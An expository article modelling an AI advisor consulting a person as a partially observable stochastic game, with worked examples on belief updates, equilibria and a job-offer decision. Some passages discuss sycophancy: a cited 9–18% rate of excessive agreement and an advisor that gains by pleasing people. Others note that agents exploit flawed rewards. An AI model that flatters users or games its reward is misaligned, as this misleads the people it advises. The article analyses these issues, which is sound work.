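# Modelling a human consulting an AI advisor as a partially observable stochastic game

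## Decisions under uncertainty, alone and with another player

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of several decision makers who act over time, each of whom sees only part of the situation and may want different things. A person consulting an AI system closely fits this description. The person brings a problem, the AI system (the advisor) replies with a recommendation, a fact or a question, and the person then decides. The advisor cannot directly observe the person's preferences, beliefs about the world, or trust in the advisor, and its reply can change all three. To write the exchange as a game, the designer of an advisor must state what each side knows, can do and wants. The question of what the advisor should aim for has a definite answer only once the designer has stated these.

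The POSG is the most general model in a family. The simplest has a single decision maker, or agent, that sees everything relevant.

### One agent that sees the state

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that acts repeatedly in a world that responds partly by chance. The state s describes everything that affects what happens next. In each state the agent picks an action a. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the world then moves to state s′, and the reward function R(s, a) gives a number for how good the step was. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) adds the Markov property, which gives the model its name: given the current state and action, the next state and the reward do not depend on anything earlier. This mainly constrains how the modeller defines the state, which must include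 a record of any past events that still matter.

The agent wants a large total of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which stays finite however long the process runs. Kaelbling and colleagues note that this sum also equals the expected undiscounted total when the process has a 1 − γ chance of stopping after each step. A γ of 0.9 can therefore describe an impatient agent, or a patient one whose task has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each step.

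A policy is a rule that tells the agent which action to take, or with what probability, given everything it has observed so far. In an MDP with discounting and no deadline, the best policy need look only at the current state. A deadline brings in the time remaining as well, because an agent on its last move has no future to prepare for. The value V(s) of a state is the expected discounted total that an agent collects from there if it acts as well as possible, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

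V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The best action is the one that attains the maximum. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A corridor has three cells. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1, after which nothing more happens, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. For the middle cell, V(M) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(M), which gives V(M) = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. For the left-hand cell, V(L) = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.976 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(L), which gives V(L) of about 0.857. To choose well in the left-hand cell, the agent needs only the value of the middle cell, not the details of what might happen there. This simplification makes single-agent problems manageable, but adding a second player disrupts it.

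### One agent that has to guess the state

Most decision makers do not see the state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps the MDP's ingredients and adds a set of observations and an observation function Z(o | s′, a), which gives the probability that the agent observes o after taking action a and arriving in state s′. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits Drake with the first explicit model of this kind. The usual reference for the general theory is Åström (1965), *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*.

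The standard example comes from Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and a report of the tiger's position, "left" or "right", that is correct with probability 0.85.

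Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Bayes' rule weighs each possibility by how well it predicted the report:

Pr(tiger left | heard left) = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

If the agent receives a second report of "left", it updates from 0.85 instead of 0.5, and the same rule gives 0.7225/0.745, or about 0.970. If the second report were "right", the two reports would cancel and the agent's belief would return to 0.5.

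The pair of probabilities that the agent carries from step to step is its belief state: a probability distribution, written μ, over the states it cannot see. In general, after action a and observation o, the new belief state is

μ′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) μ(s) / Pr(o | a, μ)

The sum on the right gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor Z then reweights that prediction by the evidence, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changed nothing in the example. It matters much more in a consultation, because a question or a recommendation may alter the state of mind that the advisor is trying to estimate.

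The belief state matters because it is a sufficient statistic. An agent that knows its current μ gains nothing from also remembering the actions and observations that produced it. One can therefore replace the POMDP with an MDP whose states are beliefs, with expected reward Σₛ μ(s)R(s, a), and the best policy for this "belief MDP" is also the best policy for the original problem. The drawback is that even two hidden states give a continuum of possible beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues also note that, oddly, the agent appears to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. This is harmless if the agent updates with a correct model of the world, because its beliefs then match the true frequencies, but that match is not guaranteed if the model is wrong.

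The best action depends on the whole probability distribution over states, not just on the most likely state. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. An agent with one move left, which must either open a door or listen for a reward of −1, should open the right-hand door only when p exceeds 0.9. The expected reward of opening it is −45 at p = 0.5, −6.5 after one report of "left" (p = 0.85) and about 6.7 after two (p = 0.970). The agent should therefore listen after one report and open the right-hand door after two, even though the most likely state is the same in both cases.

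The same numbers can be used to work out when an agent should give up reward for information. If an agent has three moves and no idea where the tiger is, its best plan is to listen twice. With probability 0.745 the two reports agree, and opening the other door is then worth about 6.7; otherwise the agent is back at even odds and uses its last move to listen again. The expected total is −2 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 1, or about 2.7, against −45 for opening a door blind. A single report followed by a single move is worth nothing, because at p = 0.85 the agent will leave both doors shut whatever it heard. In this framework, information has value only through the later actions it might change, and how long an agent should listen depends on how accurate the reports are. With no deadline, the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two reports. Kaelbling and colleagues found that when the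 accuracy of listening drops from 0.85 to 0.65, the required lead rises to five.

In a POMDP, every action may earn reward, change the state and produce evidence. The agent weighs these three effects together, so there is no separate category of information-gathering actions. The agent must know T, Z and R in advance, as Monahan stresses, and is uncertain only about the current state. This still allows for unknown constants, because they can be made part of the hidden state. Garrido-Merchán describes this construction for unknown parameters of the world, and it works equally well for a person's unknown preferences.

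### A second player

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, modelled several decision makers in a world with changing states more than a decade before Åström's paper. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game. In a stochastic game, also known as a Markov game, the players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time, and their combined actions determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Shapley's games had two players with exactly opposed interests and, according to the *Stochastic game* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, a positive chance of ending at every step, which has the same effect as discounting in an MDP.

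Taking away the players' view of the state gives the POSG. As a mathematical object it was not quite new when computer scientists took it up, since a POSG with a fixed number of steps is a kind of extensive game with imperfect information, which game theorists had studied since the 1950s. What Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, added in 2004 was an exact method that carries the step-by-step computation of POMDPs over to several players. A symposium version of the same paper, by Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, defines the game as a tuple ⟨I, S, μ₀, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}⟩ (with b₀ where μ₀ stands here):

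- I is the finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n.
- S is the finite set of states, which no agent need see.
- μ₀ is the probability distribution from which chance picks the first state.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes up a joint action.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i may receive.
- P(s′, o₁, …, oₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) is the probability that joint action (a₁, …, aₙ) in state s leads to state s′ and gives each agent i its observation oᵢ. It combines the transition and observation functions of the POMDP.
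- Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) is the reward to agent i, which may depend on what everyone does.

At each stage, all agents act at once, and each then receives its reward and its own observation. The definition does not specify whether an agent sees what the others did. In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this depends on the environment, which may or may not include the other agents' actions in an observation. Anyone modelling a consultation must therefore choose whether the advisor observes the person's final decision, and each choice gives a different game.

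The other models are special cases of the POSG. A POSG with one agent is a POMDP, and a POMDP whose observations reveal the state is an MDP. A POSG in which all agents have the same reward function is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP.

| Model | Agents | What each agent sees | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | one | the state | one reward function |
| POMDP | one | its observations | one reward function |
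| Markov game | two or more | the state | one per agent |
| Dec-POMDP | two or more | its own observations | one, the same for all |
| POSG | two or more | its own observations | one per agent |

Assistance games are a kind of Dec-POMDP in which a person and an AI share one reward function that only the person knows at the start.

Two agents that share a reward can still hold different beliefs, so the single-agent method no longer works. Suppose two agents face the tiger's doors and each hears its own independent report. The first hears "left" and puts the tiger there with probability 0.85. The probability that the second agent also heard "left" is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or 0.745, so the first agent is less sure of its partner's opinion than of the tiger's position. If the outcome depends on which doors they both open, the first agent needs a view on both, and on what its partner does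 after hearing "left". The partner faces the same problem, and no single distribution over states describes the situation for both of them. Bernstein and colleagues therefore enlarge the belief state so that each agent holds a joint distribution over the hidden state and the other agents' plans for the rest of the game. The number of such plans grows so quickly with the number of steps that exact solutions are feasible only for very small games.

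### What it means to solve a game

An agent on its own can ask for the best policy. In a game that request is incomplete, because how well a policy does depends on what the others are doing. Let πᵢ be agent i's policy, π₋ᵢ the policies of everyone else, and Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) the expected total reward that agent i then collects. A best response to π₋ᵢ is a policy that makes this total as large as possible while the others' policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest:

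Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Work on algorithms often uses a looser condition. For example, *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) seeks policies from which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by deviating.

Proving that an equilibrium exists is seldom the hard part. When a POSG has finitely many steps, states, actions and observations, each player has finitely many deterministic plans. One can in principle list them all and treat the game as a single choice of plan by each player. Nash's theorem of 1950 then guarantees at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. Randomising is sometimes necessary, because a penalty taker who always shoots left will lose to a goalkeeper who knows it,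 whereas a lone agent in an MDP never needs to randomise. A stronger result holds for discounted games with a visible state. Shapley proved that when two players have opposed interests, an equilibrium exists in policies that depend only on the current state. *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) recounts how Fink and Takahashi extended this to any finite number of players and any rewards.

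A game may have several equilibria, and an equilibrium may be a poor outcome. Garrido-Merchán uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is the best response to either choice, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, which gives each player 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

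Conflicting interests cause that failure, but players with identical interests can also end up with a worse outcome than necessary. Suppose two players both receive a reward of 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, but so is both choosing B, because a player who switches to A alone lowers the reward from 1 to 0. Separate players can therefore get stuck at B. A single planner controlling both players would face only an MDP with joint actions and would choose A for each. Making the rewards equal would not remove the difficulty. If matching on either A or B gave a reward of 2, the planner could pick either, but separate players would still have to choose the same one.

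The method of Hansen and colleagues solves a game in a weaker sense when the agents' rewards differ than when they share one. It discards an agent's plan if some mixture of that agent's other plans does at least as well in every state and against every plan the others still have. When the agents share a reward, at least one best combination of plans survives, and the algorithm can identify it at the end. When their rewards differ, the algorithm leaves each player with a shortlist, and choosing from it requires a further assumption about how the players will behave. The algorithm may also have removed an equilibrium of interest by discarding a plan that was merely no better than the alternatives.

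Equilibrium also requires each player's policy to be a best response to what the others actually do, but the definition does not explain how players come to know this. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment is sound while that player's policy stays the same, but fails when both are learning at once. A person who has consulted an advisor only a few times has had little chance to learn its policy, and may not choose optimally even given what they have learned. An equilibrium between the two describes how they would behave if each knew the other's policy and responded optimally, so a designer of advisors should treat it as a prediction about real consultations only to the extent that people come close to doing this.

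## A consultation written as a game

To write a consultation as a POSG, a modeller has to fill in the tuple for two players, the person and the advisor. For example, Dana has a job offer and asks an AI system whether to take it. Such questions are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations with the company's assistant Claude. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, and 26% of these guidance conversations concerned work and careers.

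Dana can take the job (Go) or keep her present one (Stay). Stay is worth 0. The value of Go depends on whether the firm is sound or shaky, and on whether Dana cares more about her career or about her life at home:

| | Go, firm sound | Go, firm shaky | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career-minded Dana | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Home-minded Dana | +2 | −12 | 0 |

Dana knows her type, and she thinks the firm is sound with probability 0.4. The advisor has evidence that puts this probability at 0.8, but it does not know her type and gives each type probability 0.5.

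### The state and who sees it

Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, built a general model of computer assistance, with examples ranging from software that helps steer a cursor to programs that teach vocabulary. They split the state into a task, a user and an assistant. In a consultation, the task component holds the world state x (for Dana, whether the firm is sound), the transcript of the conversation and any decision the person has made. The user component is the person's internal state, which consists of her preferences θ, her belief b about the world and her trust w, which determines how far b moves when the advisor tells her something. The assistant component is the advisor's belief state μ.

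Each player sees only part of the state. Dana sees the transcript and her own state of mind, but not x or μ. The advisor sees the transcript and its evidence about the firm, but not θ, b or w. When the advisor answers honestly, it copies the 0.8 from its component of the state into the transcript, where Dana can read it and revise b. The example assumes that Dana knows her own preferences, but Gori and colleagues point out that some of a user's characteristics may be hidden even from the user. If Dana were unsure what she wanted, θ would be hidden from both players.

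The variables the modeller includes in the internal state determine which messages can be useful. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) treats work with a language model as a POMDP whose hidden part is the user's intent, meaning the task and the constraints revealed so far. The intent can change at every turn, and the language model sees only the user's words and the history. This suits an assistant that carries out requests, but it would leave out Dana's difficulty, because she may know exactly what she wants and still have a poor estimate of the firm. If the model has no variable for her belief, the advisor has no reason to tell her a fact. The internal state can also include memory. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), a study of belief-biased agents, the assistant can learn to distinguish users with severe memory decay, who need to hear directly what to do, from users who need only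 a hint.

### One round of the conversation

Gori and colleagues describe the interaction with four kinds of function. Let the person be player 1 and the advisor player 2, and write s for the joint state, sᵢ for player i's own component and k for the task component:

- The observation function Pᵢ(oᵢ | s) gives the probability that player i observes oᵢ in joint state s.
- The internal transition function Pᵢ(sᵢ′ | oᵢ, sᵢ) gives the probability that this observation changes the player's component from sᵢ to sᵢ′.
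- The policy πᵢ(aᵢ | sᵢ′, oᵢ) gives the probability that the player then takes action aᵢ.
- The external transition function P(k′ | k, aᵢ) gives the probability that the action changes the task from k to k′.

Any of these functions may also produce a reward. A modeller can therefore penalise Dana for the effort of reading a long reply, as well as reward her for a good job.

A round has four turns: the person observes and updates her internal state, the person acts, the advisor observes and updates its own state, and the advisor sends a message. Dana's consultation takes a round and a half. In the first round, she reads the offer, arrives at b = 0.4 and writes to the advisor. The advisor reads her question, updates μ and replies that the firm is sound with probability 0.8. In the second round, she reads the reply, revises b and chooses. The advisor can't affect her choice after that, and whether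 it sees the choice matters only if she comes back, because the choice is evidence about her preferences and her trust.

The person's internal transition function captures most of what is distinctive about advice. The same sentence may change b a lot in a trusting person and hardly at all in a wary one, and it may change w for the next conversation. The function also allows θ to change. The basic example holds θ fixed, and the section "When advice changes what the person wants" covers the case where it changes.

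Two modellers may divide the same behaviour differently between these functions. Gori and colleagues give the example of imperfect memory, which a modeller can write as either a faulty observation or a change in the internal state. A similar choice arises if Dana reads the reply and still believes 0.4. She may have skimmed past the number, or read it and not believed it. Her decision is the same in both cases, but a clearer message would help only in the first.

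In a POSG all players act at once, whereas a conversation proceeds by turns. Gori and colleagues model turns by adding a turn counter to the state and giving each player a "no operation" action. On Dana's turn, the joint action consists of her choice and the advisor's "no operation". The transition function takes a different form for each value of the counter. One round of conversation becomes four steps of the POSG, so a modeller who discounts future rewards should do so once per round, not at every step.

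*Agent Environment Cycle Games* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) proves the general result behind this construction, that turn-taking games and POSGs can represent each other. To convert simultaneous moves into turns, each player commits to an action in turn, hidden from the others, and the environment then resolves all the actions together. Gori and colleagues need the opposite conversion, from turns to simultaneous moves.

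The order of moves still matters in practice. Terry and colleagues describe a popular test environment in which pursuers move, evaders then move at random, and the program then checks for captures. A pursuer's reward therefore depends partly on a move that comes after its own. An advisor's reward likewise depends on what the person does with its message.

### How advice differs from action

If the advisor could accept the job on Dana's behalf, its action would change the task directly. A message changes only the transcript. Any further effect on the world has to pass through Dana's internal state and her choice. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, express this in a formula. With m for the message and a for the person's action, and with Dana's hidden variables in place of theirs, it reads

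Pr(x′ | x, θ, b, w, m) = Σₐ Pr(a | θ, b, w, m) T(x′ | x, a)

Here x and x′ describe the world before and after the person acts. The first factor in the sum is the human model, the advisor's assumption about what the person will do after hearing m. The second factor describes how the world responds to her action and does not depend on m. A message that leaves the probability of every action unchanged therefore has no effect on the current outcome, although it may affect later outcomes by changing her trust. Advice also cannot produce an outcome that none of her actions could have produced.

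Research on teams of machines had already separated messages from actions. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, add an alphabet of messages to a Dec-POMDP, with a penalty for each message sent. The transition probabilities and the shared reward depend on the agents' actions alone, but messages matter because each agent uses those it has received to choose its actions. The separation is a convenience, since one can rewrite such a model as an ordinary Dec-POMDP. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) relies on this reduction. Goldman and Zilberstein's algorithms also assume that one exchange of messages reveals the whole state to both agents. That assumption does not hold for a person whose goals are, as De Peuter and Kaski put it, usually tacit and too complex to describe accurately.

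Gori and colleagues define two terms that make the boundary between advising and acting precise. Delegation means that the user and the assistant can both bring about the same change in the task. Modulation means that every action of the user passes through the assistant, as when software translates hand movements into cursor movements. Advice reverses modulation, because the advisor's influence passes through the person. An AI system that can also send Dana's acceptance email has moved from advice to delegation, even if it never does so.

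Empirical results vary on how strongly the first factor responds to a message. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each participant then saw one of two fixed AI recommendations, one aggressive and one conservative, and could revise the allocation. Although 81% revised their allocations, only about 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over to the final portfolios.

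In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the money to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed their behaviour. Anthropic, by contrast, cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute in which people were very likely to adopt AI guidance, whether the stakes were low or high. These tasks differ too much to yield a single rate at which people follow advice. A pension allocation depends heavily on beliefs about risk and return, while a donation may depend more on values that a short conversation doesn't change.

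De Peuter and Kaski see two advantages in leaving the decision to the person. She can consider a suggestion with little effort and quickly reject a bad one, and she keeps control where safety matters. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, their advising assistant earned the simulated person more reward than assistants that first learned the person's goals and then acted for them. A hybrid that could both advise and act did better still, but left the person with less control. The simulated people chose by rules that the researchers had specified, so the experiments don't show how real people would respond.

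The advisor can also stay silent, and sometimes this is its best action. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models an advisor that is always correct and chooses only whether to give advice. Without advice, the person is right every time in familiar situations but only 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The advisor earns a reward only when the person decides correctly. It cannot observe the person's engagement, which is the probability that they follow advice. Engagement falls by 30% whenever advice was unnecessary, and rises when advice prevented a mistake or when the person made one.

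Five unnecessary messages in a row reduce the person's engagement from 1 to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If an unfamiliar situation follows, advice gives them a 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.3, or about 0.42, chance of being right, whereas at full engagement they would be certain to be right. In the simulations, people were right 83.6% of the time with constant advice, 65.1% with none, and 86.6% with a policy that spoke about half the time. Steyvers and Mayer did not test these engagement rules on people, but the model shows how unnecessary messages can make later advice less effective by lowering engagement, without the designer adding a penalty for each message.

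### The best advisor policy

Gori and colleagues define assistance as behaviour of the non-user agent that is intended to maximise the user's rewards. In terms of the person's expected total reward V₁, the best assistance is

π₂* = argmax over π₂ of V₁(π₁, π₂)

This resembles a best response, but an ordinary best response by the advisor would maximise its own total, V₂. The definition also holds π₁ fixed, so the best advisor for a person who checks every claim may be a poor one for someone who follows every recommendation.

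Gori and colleagues prefer a POSG to the less general Dec-POMDP, in which both players would receive the user's reward. A Dec-POMDP seems to fit because the definition contains only that reward, but the assistant usually has no direct access to it. Even if it had, it might reason differently from the user, for example by pursuing the user's long-term total when the user favours short-term gains.

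The first reason is weak because players can share a reward that only one of them can see, as in assistance games. The second is stronger and shows that V₁ is ambiguous when a person's choices conflict with her long-term interests. Another reason to use the POSG is that developers train advisors on signals they choose, which may differ from the person's reward. Anthropic found excessive agreement or praise in 9% of the guidance conversations, and in 18% of those where the person pushed back. The company suspects that training for helpfulness and empathy is partly responsible. A modeller who sets R₂ equal to R₁ from the start cannot represent an advisor that gains by pleasing people. The POSG keeps R₂, which describes what the advisor pursues, separate from V₁, which measures how well it serves the person.

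### What the model assumes

Like every model in the family, this one assumes the Markov property. But people remember more than the last exchange, and Dana may distrust the advisor because of something it told her a year ago. Gori and colleagues write that a modeller can restore the property by adding to the current state either past states or a hidden variable that summarises the person's memory. A modeller can also test whether an earlier state still helps to predict the next one. In Dana's case w serves as the summary, which works if last year's bad advice affects her only through her present level of trust. Either addition makes the state larger and the problem harder to solve.

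The model also assumes that the person maximises reward, a view of human behaviour with many critics. Gori and colleagues defend it by arguing that any observed behaviour is optimal under some reward function, so the assumption is just a generic way to describe goals. They add that models of this kind have successfully described motor control, speech and perception. The first part of this defence leaves the assumption without content, because it fits any behaviour. If Dana takes a job because the advisor flattered her, her choice is optimal under some reward function, and flattery would be good assistance from an advisor that maximised that function. Gori and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function needs additional assumptions before it can be treated as normative. One they mention is bounded rationality, the assumption that people choose in their own best interest within the limits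 of their situation and abilities. The definition of best assistance needs some assumption of this kind, because it uses the person's reward to measure what is good for her.

The reward must also combine everything at stake into a single number. Dana's −12 combines lost income and disruption at home using fixed weights. Gori and colleagues answer that designers have produced good interfaces by optimising a single objective, and that a reward can encode any objective a designer can state, including comfort. They also warn that agents can exploit flaws in such rewards. This risk seems greater for an advisor than for a keyboard layout, because the quality of a career decision is harder to measure than an error rate.

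Gori and colleagues also list as a limitation that the players' sets of actions are fixed. This matters a good deal for advice, because good advice often introduces an option the person had not considered. If the advisor suggests that Dana ask the firm for two days a week at home, it has added a third action to the game. They propose starting with a large set of actions and blocking those the user does not yet know, but this works only for options the modeller has foreseen. They accept that the model suits well-defined tasks better than open-ended ones, and Dana's choice between Go and Stay was set up to be well defined.

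### What advice is worth to Dana

If Dana believes that the firm is sound with probability p, the expected value of Go is

- 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 if she is career-minded
- 2p − 12(1 − p) = 14p − 12 if she is home-minded

Staying is worth 0, so a career-minded Dana should go when p exceeds 0.5, and a home-minded Dana when p exceeds 12/14, or about 0.857. Her initial belief of 0.4 is below both thresholds, so either type stays if the advisor remains silent.

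Suppose instead that the advisor reports its 0.8 and Dana fully believes it. Going is now worth 6 to her if she is career-minded and −0.8 if she is home-minded, so the first type goes and the second stays. The advisor does not need to know which type she is, because she applies her own preferences to the number. If it had to decide for her, it would have to make the same choice for both types:

| What the advisor does | Career-minded Dana | Home-minded Dana | Expected value |
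|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | stays, 0 | stays, 0 | 0 |
| Reports 0.8 and is believed | goes, 6 | stays, 0 | 3 |
| Decides on Go for her | goes, 6 | goes, −0.8 | 2.6 |

The last column averages over the two types, each with probability 0.5. All values use the advisor's estimate of 0.8 as the true chance that the firm is sound. By Dana's initial estimate of 0.4, going would be worth −2 to her if she were career-minded, so before the conversation she would have thought a policy of going was a mistake.

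Advising achieves 0.4 more than deciding because the advisor doesn't know Dana's type. If it did, it could decide for her and also achieve 3. The gap depends on the evidence. If the firm is sound with probability p, choosing Go for a Dana of unknown type is worth the average of the two expressions, 17p − 11, which is positive only when p exceeds about 0.647. At p = 0.6, an advisor that decides for her must therefore choose Stay and obtain 0. An advisor that reports 0.6 and is believed obtains 1 on average, because a career-minded Dana goes and gains 2, while the other type stays and gets 0. Above p = 0.857, both types want to go, so advising and deciding do equally well. De Peuter and Kaski argue more generally that an assistant that acts without knowing the person's reward has to be more averse to risk than one that advises, because nobody will stop it from making a bad decision.

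Honest advice can be worth 3 even if Dana doesn't fully believe it. With any belief between 0.5 and 0.857, she takes the new job if she is career-minded and stays where she is if she is home-minded. If the report leaves her belief at 0.4, advice is worth 0, while deciding for her is still worth 2.6. Whether advising Dana or deciding for her serves her better therefore depends on how she responds to the report.

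## Fixing a model of the person turns the game into a POMDP

Solving Dana's game in full would mean finding a policy for her and a policy for the advisor, each a best response to the other. Designers of assistants hardly ever attempt this. Instead, they assume a rule for how the person responds to each message, then look for the advisor's best policy given that rule. This makes the person part of the environment, so the game becomes a POMDP for the advisor.

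### Why the full game is so hard

Complexity theorists classify a problem by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the length of its description. The problem here is to decide whether any policy earns at least a given total reward before a deadline. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that this is P-complete for an MDP, so an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. For a POMDP it is PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory is enough, though the known algorithms can take exponential time. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proved that it is NEXP-complete for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents. NEXP contains the problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in exponential time, and it is provably larger than P. No algorithm can therefore solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, even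 though the agents share the same reward.

The proof shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from the puzzle of covering a huge board with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. In the game, each of two agents sees one location on the board and must name the tile that belongs there, without knowing the other's location. They can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same valid tiling, so finding good policies means solving the puzzle for the whole board, even though the game can be described briefly.

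Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition adds complexity* studies POSGs in which two teams compete. Deciding whether one team has policies that guarantee it a positive reward, whatever the other team does, is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle. This class is at least as large as NEXP, since the machine can also get the answer to any NP problem in one step. The hardness proof needs at least two agents on each team, so it does not settle the case of one advisor and one person.

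*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* shows that the problem becomes easier, dropping to NP-complete, when the agents' observations together reveal the state and neither agent affects what happens to the other or what the other sees. A consultation does not meet the last condition, because a message is useful only if it changes what the person sees. These complexity results are all worst-case, and one can solve a game as small as Dana's by hand, but they rule out a general method that stays fast as conversations get longer and people have more possible states of mind.

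### Moving the person into the environment

Suppose the advisor takes the person's way of responding as given. She reads message m and revises her belief and trust from (b, w) to (b′, w′). She then takes action a according to her preferences θ and her new state of mind. The product of these two steps is the human model, written H:

H(a, b′, w′ | θ, b, w, m) = P₁(b′, w′ | θ, b, w, m) π₁(a | θ, b′, w′)

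The world responds to her action with probability T(x′ | x, a). Summing over everything she might do gives

Pr(x′, b′, w′ | x, θ, b, w, m) = Σₐ H(a, b′, w′ | θ, b, w, m) T(x′ | x, a)

The left-hand side contains only the current state, the next state and the advisor's message, so it is the transition function of a problem with one agent. The state here includes the person's mind as well as the world, whereas De Peuter and Kaski's formula in the previous section covered only the world. Her expected reward becomes a function of the state and the message in the same way.

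The person's actions, including anything she writes back, are now the advisor's observations. When the advisor sees her do a, it updates its belief state by

μ′(x′, θ, b′, w′) ∝ Σ μ(x, θ, b, w) H(a, b′, w′ | θ, b, w, m) T(x′ | x, a)

where the sum runs over x, b and w. There is no sum over a, because the advisor saw which action she took. If it also observes something about the outcome, the right-hand side gains a factor Z, as in any POMDP. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit Shah and colleagues with showing in 2020 that an assistance game becomes a POMDP of this kind once the designer fixes the person's policy. They call it an assistance POMDP.

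The construction relies on w to summarise whatever Dana remembers of earlier advice. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues) gives the general condition for games with a visible state: if one player's fixed policy depends only on the current state, the other player faces an MDP, but if that policy depends on the history, the original state is no longer sufficient.

### The price of a question

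A POMDP planner values a question by how the answer would change what the advisor does. Suppose the system can first ask Dana whether she cares more about her career or her life at home, and she answers truthfully. A system that decides for her obtains 2.6 without asking and 3 once it knows her type. The answer is therefore worth 0.4, and the system should ask if the loss of Dana's time and patience is less than that. If the system instead advises Dana and she fully believes its report of 0.8, it already obtains 3. Her answer would not change its message, so asking has no value.

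If the firm is sound with probability p, the answer is worth this much to a system that decides for her:

0.5 max(0, 20p − 10) + 0.5 max(0, 14p − 12) − max(0, 17p − 11)

The value peaks at about 1.47 when p is about 0.647, where the system would otherwise be indifferent between Go and Stay. It is zero below 0.5 and above 0.857, where both types of Dana want the same thing.

The question has zero value to the advisor only if Dana accepts a number without evidence. Suppose instead that she ignores the number unless the advisor sets out its evidence, and that reading the evidence reduces her payoff by 0.5. Sending the evidence to both types gives an expected payoff of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. If the advisor knows her type, it can skip the evidence for a home-minded Dana, who will stay anyway, and the expected payoff rises to 0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75. The question is now worth 0.25.

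### An advisor for people with blind spots

De Peuter and Kaski model a person the advisor has never met, using two sets of hidden parameters. The first, θ, describes her preferences. The second, written φ here, describes her biases, including limits on her thinking and mistaken views of the problem. φ has the same role as b in Dana's case, except that it does not change during the task. Each pair (θ, φ) gives the advisor a different MDP, and the advisor updates a probability distribution over the pairs as it sees how she responds. Her responses may never be enough to separate θ from φ, because different pairs may predict the same behaviour.

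The advice takes the form of asking whether she has considered some action m. Let Q(a) be the value of action a as she sees it. She starts with an idea of her own, which is a with probability proportional to

p(a) exp(β₁Q(a))

Here p(a) is a prior distribution over the actions, and β₁ measures how reliably she picks the best one. At β₁ = 0 her choice depends on p(a) alone, and as β₁ grows she almost always finds the best option. She then compares her idea with the advice, and switches from a to m with probability

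exp(β₂[Q(m) − Q(a)]) / (1 + exp(β₂[Q(m) − Q(a)]))

The second step has its own parameter because comparing two options is easier than searching through all of them.

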